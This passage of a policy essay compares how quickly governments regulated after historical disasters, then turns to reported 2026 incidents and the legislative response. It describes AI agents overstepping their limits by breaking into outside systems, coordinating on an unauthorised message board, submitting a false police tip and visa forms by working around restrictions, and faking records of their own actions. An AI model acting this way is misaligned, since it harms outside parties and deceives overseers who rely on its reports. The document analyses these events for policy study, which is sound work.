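| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | No harm to trace | None | Funding agency | Yes | Hardly any industry | – | 2 years | Condition of funding |
| Love Canal, 1978 | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes, with limited powers | Partly | Against | – | 2 years 4 months | Statute |
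| Covid-19, 2020 | Over 7 million dead | Disputed | Yes | International agency, weak | No | Minor role | Strong | About 5 years | Treaty without enforcement |
| Sultana explosion, 1865 | Over 1,700 dead | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear | – | Nearly 6 years | Statute |
| CFCs, 1974 | Future skin cancers | Suspected | No | Weak at first | By 1987 | Against, then for | Weak | 13 years | Treaty |
| Asbestos in Britain, 1898 | Very many deaths over decades | Slowly | After decades | Yes | Partly | Against | – | 33 years | Agency rule |
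| Leaded petrol in the US, 1922 | Low-level poisoning of the population | Slowly | Workers only | Weak until 1970 | Yes | Against, then divided | – | 51 years | Agency rule |
| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | Over $4 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes, with gaps | No | Against | Weak | No rule before the next crisis | Inquiry |
| Atomic weapons, 1945 | Two cities destroyed | Yes | Yes | New UN commission | Yes | Minor role | Strong | No agreement | None |

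### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The size of the harm explains the least. The regulator halted new permits within months of the accident at Three Mile Island, although nobody died. After Covid-19 killed millions, governments took about five years to adopt a treaty, which has no enforcement. They had acted faster after SARS, a respiratory disease that killed about 800 people in 2003, and revised the International Health Regulations in 2005. The Option Space, an online publication on AI and geopolitics, reasonably doesn't count this as a new treaty, but the revised regulations bind the World Health Organization's members.

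Oil spills show the same thing. In 2010 a blowout at BP's Deepwater Horizon drilling platform killed eleven workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues 2017, *Introduction* to *Policy Shock*), roughly nineteen times what the Exxon Valdez spilled. Yet four years later, in conference slides titled *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) gave the disaster as a possible example of limited or cosmetic change.

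The link may be weak partly because people judge an accident against what they are used to. In *Recalibrating Risk*, another talk at the same conference, Wiener (2014) suggests that an accident may cause more scandal in a safer society. Both speakers also stress how near the event feels, which depends on technology as well as distance. After Chernobyl, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that American reactors had different designs and stronger containment, and that it had already dealt with the causes of the accident. If House members reasoned the same way, that would help explain the sharp drop in support on votes tied to Chernobyl.

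Whether the harm can be tied to a dated event seems to matter more than the number of deaths. Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs have the longest lags in the table, and all three began with a warning about harm that people couldn't see happening. But part of the difference comes from how the lag is measured. Historians usually count from the last large disaster before the law, while for slow harms they count from the first correct warning. If the count for CFCs starts with the report of the ozone hole, the lag is about the same as for Love Canal.

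Visible harm didn't always lead to regulation. In the 1920s, the deaths of workers who handled the lead additive in gasoline made people think of it as a danger in factories, and sales to the public resumed.

Regulation can come before the cause of a harm is proven, and a known cause doesn't guarantee regulation. In most cases where regulation came quickly, the cause was obvious. But stock exchanges introduced trading pauses before investigators had explained the flash crash, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. Long-Term Capital Management's losses were easy to trace, yet no borrowing limit followed. Officials seem able to act on a strong suspicion when the remedy is cheap or the technology's makers have stopped resisting.

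Whether a harm had identifiable victims does not reliably predict whether regulation followed. Newspaper stories about particular children helped after the elixir, but trading and reactor permits were paused without such stories. Balleisen lists villains as well as victims among the things that distinguish significant change from cosmetic change. The presence of both might explain why Congress acted after Love Canal, which had named companies and frightened families, even though scientists disputed the harm.

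Whether a body already had the power to act made a clearer difference. The trading pauses, the halt on reactor permits and the guidelines on recombinant DNA all came from such bodies, and none needed a statute. But two cases don't fit this pattern. Britain already had factory inspectors, and one of them reported the danger of asbestos in 1898, but limits on the dust took another 33 years. Steamboats had no central regulator in 1852, yet Congress passed a detailed law 33 days after the Henry Clay burned.

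The 1852 law probably passed so quickly because much of its text already existed. The lack of a prepared remedy also helps explain why Congress took nearly six years to act after the Sultana, when it had to design an agency. Balleisen lists the same factor first, describing it as how deeply the government had invested in reforms that opponents had blocked. There are exceptions here too. A prepared remedy was not enough on its own for leaded petrol, which alcohol could have replaced from the start, or for oil spills, on which Congress had years of drafts. The rule on testing new drugs passed even though it was in no earlier bill.

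Industry opposition accounts for most of the long delays in regulation, namely those over asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs. But Congress passed laws despite strong opposition after Love Canal and the 2008 financial crisis. Industry opposition seems to cause decades of delay mainly when no event gives legislators a reason to override it.

What the industry, or a rival state, would have to give up may matter more than any of the seven factors in the table. A five-minute pause in trading cost brokers almost nothing, while a ban on asbestos would have ended an industry. This also explains why American–Soviet rivalry blocked the control of atomic weapons in 1946 but not the Chernobyl conventions forty years later, which required much less. Fast responses therefore tend to be mild, and ranking responses by speed partly ranks them by how little they required. The Sultana is an exception, since an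 inspection service would hardly have ruined steamboat owners but still took six years.

How much a rule costs firms is also a separate matter from how large a government programme it creates. By 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency had spent about $30 billion cleaning up toxic waste sites under the Superfund law. The law that followed Bhopal made factories report their toxic emissions, and the agency spent $6.6 million on that reporting programme in 2004. Kahn argues that large programmes follow when there are a great many sites and nobody left in business to penalise. Fines and public shame can change what a working factory does, but nobody is running an abandoned dump to respond to them.

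### Two lists of conditions for treaties

The Option Space compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and Covid-19, with a shorter look at SARS and Ebola, to find out when a warning leads to an international agreement. It lists five conditions that should be in place when the event happens:

- an established body with the expertise and standing to bring governments together;
- clear evidence of what caused the harm;
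- harm that crosses borders;
- governments whose interests point the same way;
- a technical or legal solution that is ready to use.

Chatham House drew its four factors from the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and Covid-19. They are whether people frame the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has the recognised authority to decide, whether institutions can carry out decisions, and whether the main actors' incentives align. Chatham House adds that reform is most likely to last after an event that harms all the major powers equally.

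The lists share two conditions, institutions and incentives. Both were lacking during Covid-19 and the response was weak, which supports including them. The ozone treaty counts against the condition that the cause be clear. Chernobyl does not fit Chatham House's point about equal harm, because two treaties followed within months even though the fallout hurt the Soviet Union and much of Europe and left the United States almost untouched. Governments may need only enough shared harm to make a modest promise worthwhile.

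The Option Space has two clear successes, Chernobyl and the ozone hole, which are too few to show which of its five conditions was necessary. It describes the conditions as overlapping and as a rough map, which seems right. Chatham House is less consistent. It explains the successful response to the 2008 crisis with four conditions that only partly match its four factors. Equal harm and a shared understanding of the problem replace framing and incentives.

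Some of the conditions are also nearly circular. An observer can always conclude that governments' incentives agreed if they sign a treaty and conflicted if they don't. Incentives can predict the result only if they are judged before the vote. It is easier to check in advance whether an institution or a draft exists, so that makes a better test even if it has less effect on the outcome.

### How little sixteen cases can prove

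The table has sixteen cases, but seven factors, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways. Most combinations are missing from the table, so nobody can hold six factors constant and vary the seventh. For example, no case has a disaster as deadly as the Sultana's in an industry with a strong regulator and a remedy ready.

Chance alone could also make a useless factor look important. If someone tossed a coin to predict whether each of the sixteen cases was fast or slow, the probability of getting at least twelve right would be about 3.8 per cent. With seven coins, one for each factor, the probability that at least one does that well is 1 − 0.962⁷, or about 24 per cent. A factor that fits three-quarters of the cases is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The real risk is higher, because whoever fills in "partly" or "mostly" already knows how the case ended.

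The cases aren't independent either. The response to Chernobyl used organizations and methods that Three Mile Island had helped to create, and the 1871 law fixed flaws in the 1852 law. Eleven of the sixteen cases are American, so a pattern in the table may come from how Congress works. Where the government normally controls the legislature, a prepared bill might matter less and the minister's opinion more.

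A better test would start with a list of events that someone drew up before looking at what followed them. The history of oil spills allows a crude version. Six very large spills came up in the American debate between 1967 and 1989: the Torrey Canyon, Santa Barbara, the Argo Merchant, the Amoco Cadiz, Ixtoc I and the Exxon Valdez. Three of them happened in or near American waters, and Congress passed a liability law within two years of two of those, Santa Barbara and the Exxon Valdez. It passed none within two years of the three spills in foreign waters. This fits the idea that nearness matters, but the list comes mostly from a congressman's account of why the country needed an oil-spill law, and he had no reason to include forgotten spills.

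## What governments did after AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 are a fairer test than the six oil spills because reporters and lawmakers were listing them before anyone could know whether a law would follow. The test is still flawed, since the public knows about most of these incidents only because the company responsible chose to disclose them.

### The incidents

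In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share code and AI models. OpenAI had meant the roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from a summary by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, of a review by two research organisations, Redwood Research and METR. The reviewers also found small-scale faking by agents of records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined.

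Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, writes that the agents breached Hugging Face's infrastructure, but Keith (2026), in *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies*, reports a researcher's account that they were looking for information on how OpenAI was scoring their work and that Hugging Face repelled them. Both could be true if Hugging Face removed agents that had already got in.

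Other companies disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026), and it disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta also revealed that its models had hacked other organisations during testing (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disclosures from Google, and further ones from OpenAI about American and Australian government websites.

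More incidents became public on 9 October, when Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* lists attempts to apply for visas on a State Department website, a false tip about a murder in Philadelphia, and the evasion of a fee on a state website, later identified as Georgia's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the number of visa applications.

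| Developer | Who was affected | What happened | Who disclosed it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | About 700 agents joined an attack on 11–13 July | Hugging Face, 3 days after the attack ended |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Break-ins from April; malicious software ran on 15 systems | Anthropic, three to four months after the earliest |
| Anthropic | Outside systems | A fourth intrusion during a cybersecurity test | Anthropic, in September |
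| Meta | Other organisations | Break-ins during testing | Meta, by mid-September |
| Google | Outside systems | Unauthorised access or probing | Google, in September |
| OpenAI | US and Australian government websites | Unauthorised access or probing | OpenAI, in September and on 2 October |
| Anthropic | US State Department | 20 visa applications in May and August, none of them processed | Anthropic, about five months after the first |
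| Anthropic | Philadelphia police | One false tip on 18 July | Anthropic, 83 days later |
| Anthropic | State of Georgia | An unpaid fee for access to public voter data | Anthropic, on 9 October |

These all look like contained losses. In September, House members who wanted a new law wrote that Congress could still act "before true catastrophes occur", which suggests that nobody had died. The accounts give numbers of agents, messages and forms but no financial losses, so nobody can compare the damage with Knight Capital's loss.

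The delays are the best reason to doubt that the losses were well contained. In the Philadelphia case, which is the best documented, Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model found a police form about an unsolved murder and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description.

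An Anthropic model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Anthropic noticed 72 days later, on 28 September, according to a Greek news report, reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did no damage because the website filtered it out, and nobody at Anthropic had been watching closely enough to stop it.

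Anthropic attributes most of these cases to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company is changing its training to make this less likely. Anthropic has also switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring works. The company warned that the same behaviour could do far more damage as models become more capable.

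### The responses by level

The table counts days from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July.

| Level | Date | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley writes to OpenAI for details of the attack | 55 |
| Inquiry | 30 September | Senate subcommittee hearing, "Rogue AI" | 76 |
| Inquiry | By 15 October | Federal Trade Commission subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | 91 |
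| Inquiry | By 24 November | European Commission asks both companies for more information | 131 |
| Voluntary commitment | 21 September | Call by national leaders for control of frontier AI | 67 |
| Voluntary commitment | 25 September | US–China channel for AI incidents | 71 |
| Voluntary commitment | 29 September | White House accord with six companies | 75 |
| Voluntary commitment | 16 October | Ten recommended practices from US agencies | 92 |
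| Voluntary commitment | 9 November | Paris Call for AI safety and security | 116 |
| Statute | 9 September | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | 55 |

The White House accord, which President Trump signed with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia, attracted the most attention. The companies promised internal controls, teams to oversee them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". At the Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could decide to stop being morally bound. Outside audits go further than letting each company vouch for itself, but a company that breaks its promise to use them faces no legal penalty.

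The agencies' ten voluntary practices address what went wrong in July more directly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to prevent agents from reaching monitoring systems. A week earlier, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had called on companies to disclose incidents at once and repair any harm, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. The head of the force, which is named after the administration's new official term for AI, is Jay Clayton, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

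The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has the legal power to compel answers, demanded documents on the security incidents and the companies' safeguards, and later asked Anthropic executives to testify. But the FTC enforces consumer protection law, which is better suited to judging whether a company misled its customers than to deciding how it should isolate agents during a test. According to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the investigation was already under way when OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, so the attack did not prompt it.

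California's two laws are the only statutes in the table, but they are easy to overrate. They create state frameworks for certifying independent evaluators of AI and registering AI auditors, so their duties fall mainly on those two groups. Both bills had been before the legislature since early 2025, so they did not originate with the incidents, though the incidents may have helped them pass. According to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, a Reuters story in The Korea Times, OpenAI announced its support at about the time Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced that he had signed the bills, which was too late to influence their passage.

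Florida went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Virginia's governor directed state officials to prepare a statewide plan for cyberattacks involving AI, with briefings at least every quarter and a practice exercise every year, as Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports. The state's AI task force will ask companies for the confidential safety reports they have given to other regulators.

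On this evidence, the incidents themselves had led only to government inquiries and voluntary commitments by early December. The lack of a federal statute after 141 days is not unusual, since Congress took longer to pass laws after the elixir deaths and the Exxon Valdez spill. The lack of an agency rule stands out more, because the SEC acted within weeks of the flash crash.

### Bills from before and after the attack

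Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Some of the most prominent were probably written before the attack.

| Proposal | Sponsors | First public | Drafted before or after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of a 2023 AI safety bill | Senators Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | November 2023 | Before, with revisions since |
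| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan | June or 23 July | Almost certainly before |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Lieu and Moran | 23 July | Probably before |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Sanders, Representative Casar | 3 September | Probably after |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler | 9 September | After |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Hawley and Murphy | Early October | After |
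| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Senators Warner, Schatz and Kim | Before the November elections | Probably after |

Sources differ on when the FRONTIER Act was introduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that Obernolte introduced it in June. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a list compiled by the fact-checking group PolitiFact, gives the date as 23 July, citing the congressional record. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents only three days before the later date. That is too little time to draft an audit system for a whole industry, so work on the bill must have begun before then.

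The Act would require developers to undergo audits and assessments scaled to their revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license the independent organisations that carry them out. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or use by emergency order if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a working way to shut down their systems, and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

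The July attack would probably not have triggered either emergency power, because it was far from catastrophic. The bills' routine duties, such as audits and incident reports, would have mattered more.

The bills that followed the attack are narrower and correspond more closely to what happened in it. Gottheimer and Lawler cited Hugging Face when they announced their bill, which would have NIST write guidelines on how organisations should track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Hawley and Murphy's bill deals with hacking. Sanders and Casar would ban "superintelligence" and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. One criterion in their definition is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which many people would not have called superintelligence before that summer.

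PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) presents Warner's bill as part of the reaction to rogue agents, but he had already published a broad framework for AI policy in July, so parts of the bill may predate that reaction.

### Warning shots, a hoax or a faulty product

On 15 September, ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to the House leaders of both parties. They called the incidents "warning shots", a term in the AI debate for events short of catastrophe that make a larger future danger credible, and warned that Congress "may not receive another warning shot". They argued that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by companies whose testing was plainly risky, and asked for laws on monitoring and independent oversight.

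Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, who all signed the letter, already had bills waiting. This fits Kingdon's account of how people with a solution attach it to a new problem, though their concern may still be sincere.

House Speaker Mike Johnson had said two days earlier that Congress could not rush AI legislation. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted him to postpone the recess until Congress passed safeguards. In the Senate that month, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

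On 14 September, Trump rejected the case for new rules. He called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also argued that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, and that restrictions could help China. Senators Joni Ernst and Rick Scott repeated the point about China at the September hearing.

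His argument about existing authority has some support. In June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after another company claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The department relied on a 2018 export control law, the Miami Herald reports. So the government could restrict a model within days when it wanted to. But an export order controls who may use a model, and it would have made no difference to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running inside OpenAI.

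Hawley, a Republican, disagreed with Trump, but told the hearing he did not know whether AI threatened humanity. MeriTalk reports that he sees an agent as a product and thinks a company that makes one recklessly should pay for the damage. His examples were an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank.

Murphy's bill would extend the main federal anti-hacking law in two ways, according to MeriTalk. Anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable. So would a developer that failed to take reasonable precautions when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either. Murphy said that the heads of large AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time".

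Lawyers on a panel in October explained why existing law might not reach that far. A negligence claim needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Criminal liability usually requires a particular state of mind, which is hard to show when nobody intended what the agent did. The Hawley–Murphy bill addresses the state-of-mind problem by making recklessness or a lack of reasonable safeguards enough for liability. It does less about the injury requirement in negligence claims. A spam tip and some unprocessed visa forms leave nobody with much to sue for, so a company could have many such accidents before liability cost it anything.

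The panel also discussed compulsory insurance modeled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents. Insurers would find it hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. One flaw could then lead to claims against all of them at once.

The companies were asking for regulation too. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September, and on 28 September it said it would not release its newest one.

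Trump asked why an industry would want this, and a lawsuit may be part of the answer. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. A company that slows down because a statute requires it has less to fear from such a claim, and its competitors must slow down as well. Hawley objected to proposals that he thought would exempt the companies from antitrust law and let them help write their own rules.

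Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, gives a better idea of what one company would accept. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could ask a court to block a model only if the model created "a foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on about the scale that California's SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The bill would also override some state laws, including SB 53.

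Safety campaigners called Anthropic's draft weak, partly because the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the commerce secretary act without going to court first. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the clause on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

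### Responses outside the United States

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which some twenty governments and the European Union joined. The text on the Finnish president's website refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities, so the incidents clearly helped prompt it. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed thresholds.

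The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. France published its own declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November, and Canada issued the same text. The shared text includes a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe and widely available.

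On 20 September, senior American and Chinese officials promised further talks on AI safety, and after Trump met President Xi Jinping the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles the duty states accepted after Chernobyl to notify each other of nuclear accidents, except that the Chernobyl duty is in a treaty.

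The European Commission had more legal power than any of these groups, because the EU's AI Act already applied to the companies' general-purpose models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Campaigners and researchers urged the Commission to use its full powers, including fines and removing a model from the market, if the answers were poor. In October, however, the Commission was still consulting on the procedural rules for enforcing the Act, according to Buza and Taha (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

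Governments did make some new law, but most of it carried out older plans. Italy issued a decree on liability in September and another in October naming its national AI authorities, both to implement the AI Act of 2024. In Australia, whose government websites OpenAI's agents had reached, an AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill got as far as being introduced. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists the bill's introduction among September's events.

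Britain responded mainly with funding. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the Budget gave £120 million to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and £60 million to cyber defences that use AI. The Law Commission of England and Wales also proposed treating software and AI systems as products for liability purposes. The proposal is close to Hawley's idea, but it is under consultation until January 2027.

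### Congress after the midterm elections

The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll doesn't show how voters judged the Hugging Face incident, because the question combined AI with data centres, which people dislike for their use of electricity and water. Voters also passed more than forty local or state measures to restrict data centres.

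*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the many investigations that incoming committee leaders promised. A new cross-party caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to examine the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The caucus has no investigators of its own, so it will rely on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies.

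In late November, Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, after Nvidia's chief executive admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Of all the AI measures, this one had the clearest support from both parties' leaders in the House, though it had little to do with agents. On 16 November the Commerce Department had issued a binding interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Export controls allowed it to do so without waiting for Congress.

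AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which safety ideas could become law. The leading ones were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a required way to shut systems down. Any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, and he still opposed measures that might slow the industry.

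Obernolte had co-written a bill over the summer, and some Republicans hoped to pass it before their majority ended on 3 January. It would establish a federal centre for AI standards and testing at $100 million a year. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes the plan as an attempt to lock in weak regulation. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and more disclosure about AI systems that help build their successors. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and the two parties had not settled how far a federal law should displace state rules, the question that held up the oil-spill bills for more than a decade.

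## Which pattern fits AI agents

Ten House members called the break-ins of 2026 warning shots, but by early December Congress had passed no law in response. People who worry about AI were already arguing about whether such an event could get a government to act. Agents can do harm in several ways, which are unlikely to have the same political effect, but they mostly argue about "an AI disaster" as if there were only one kind.

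### The dispute over warning shots

The simplest view is that people ignore a danger until something makes it feel real. *Warning shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with a blood test. The writer knew that a habit was unhealthy but kept it up until a routine test showed high blood fat. The writer then changed the habit almost at once, despite learning nothing new about the risk.

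Legislatures may work the same way. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post that favours halting work on the most advanced AI, attributes the public's hesitation partly to the gap between the harm AI has done so far and the harm its critics predict. An incident narrows that gap by giving legislators an actual event to respond to instead of a forecast. Congress's record before 2026 supports this. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress did little about it, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (Scripps News).

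People often define a warning shot by its effect. If only events that persuade people count, nobody can refute the claim that political action requires a warning shot. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in laboratory tests, and most people paid little attention.

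Some campaigners for a pause in AI development reply that an incident persuades only people who were ready to understand it. Suppose an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment lets several thousand patients die. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and their lawyers would prefer whichever explanation protected their client. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest. On this view, a warning works only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and know what to do next. Campaigners would therefore have to do the same slow work of persuasion whether or not a disaster comes.

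The reactions to the Hugging Face attack fit this reply, since Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax while Hawley saw a faulty product. But the historical cases suggest that having prepared specialists matters more than having a prepared public. Few people followed the drug bill of 1938, and California's engineers won building codes with little public pressure. In both cases, a small group could explain the event and had a proposal for responding to it.

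A more pessimistic argument, inspired by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that AI developers cannot learn from failures the way engineers do. *Will there be warning shots?* compares them with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in January 1967. The engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model caused it. Chatbots still flattered users excessively in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide.

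A clear disaster would also probably come from a fairly weak AI, because one far more capable than humans would not make a clumsy mistake that people could stop in time. The public might then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a disease, AI companies could argue that the world needed more powerful AI to defend against the next one. The possibility that Covid-19 came from a laboratory leak did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research. Still, according to the page, a small disaster can lead to a much larger response than it seems to justify. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. Politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if they had prepared beforehand.

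The comparison with NASA is fair for a model's internal workings but too pessimistic about the equipment and procedures around the model. Outside reviewers read the messages that OpenAI's agents had exchanged, and Anthropic traced its model's false police tip to instructions that had not ruled out submitting forms. A regulator can require isolated networks and better monitoring without knowing why a model behaved as it did, just as the NIH required containment for recombinant DNA before anyone knew whether the bacteria were dangerous. These rules only work if the containment is strong enough for the model inside it, and OpenAI's containment was not strong enough.

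Another group rejects the comparison with steamboats and asbestos. It argues that politicians could wait for those disasters because they were unlikely to be among the victims. A single AI disaster could kill everyone, including heads of government, without a smaller disaster happening first. Leaders who understood this would prepare in advance, as countries prepare for war before anyone attacks. Supporters of this argument cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one.

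But those governments used that knowledge to build the bomb, and the 1946 control plan failed. A leader who believes that AI could kill everyone may conclude that a rival must not develop it first. Leaders also have to believe the danger is real. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP, but Trump was not persuaded.

### Small incidents and large ones

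Making a company pay for small accidents encourages it to prevent large ones only if the same precautions prevent both. Otherwise, the company may do best by preventing only the small accidents. This point from the debate on liability complicates all the positions above. For example, Anthropic could stop its models from sending false tips by blocking web forms, but that wouldn't stop a model from helping someone design a weapon. Isolating test agents properly, however, would prevent small break-ins and probably some large ones.

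One proposal would therefore let courts add punitive damages to compensation, but only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. Courts would find that hard to estimate, but the same principle applies to legislatures. A legislature that waits for a warning before regulating is relying on the warning to have the same cause as the disaster it fears. In the worked example on waiting, only warnings that share that cause should count towards the probability *q*, which makes waiting less attractive.

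### Three kinds of harm from agents

The factors that distinguished fast regulation from slow in the historical cases also distinguish three kinds of harm that agents could cause. The table's entries are judgements, and some will change as companies use agents more.

| Factor | Traceable intrusion or financial loss | Thin harm from very many agents | Fast cascade among interacting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
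| Example | One company's agents break into another's systems | Small frauds on millions of people, or displaced work | Several firms' agents react to one another and payments stop |
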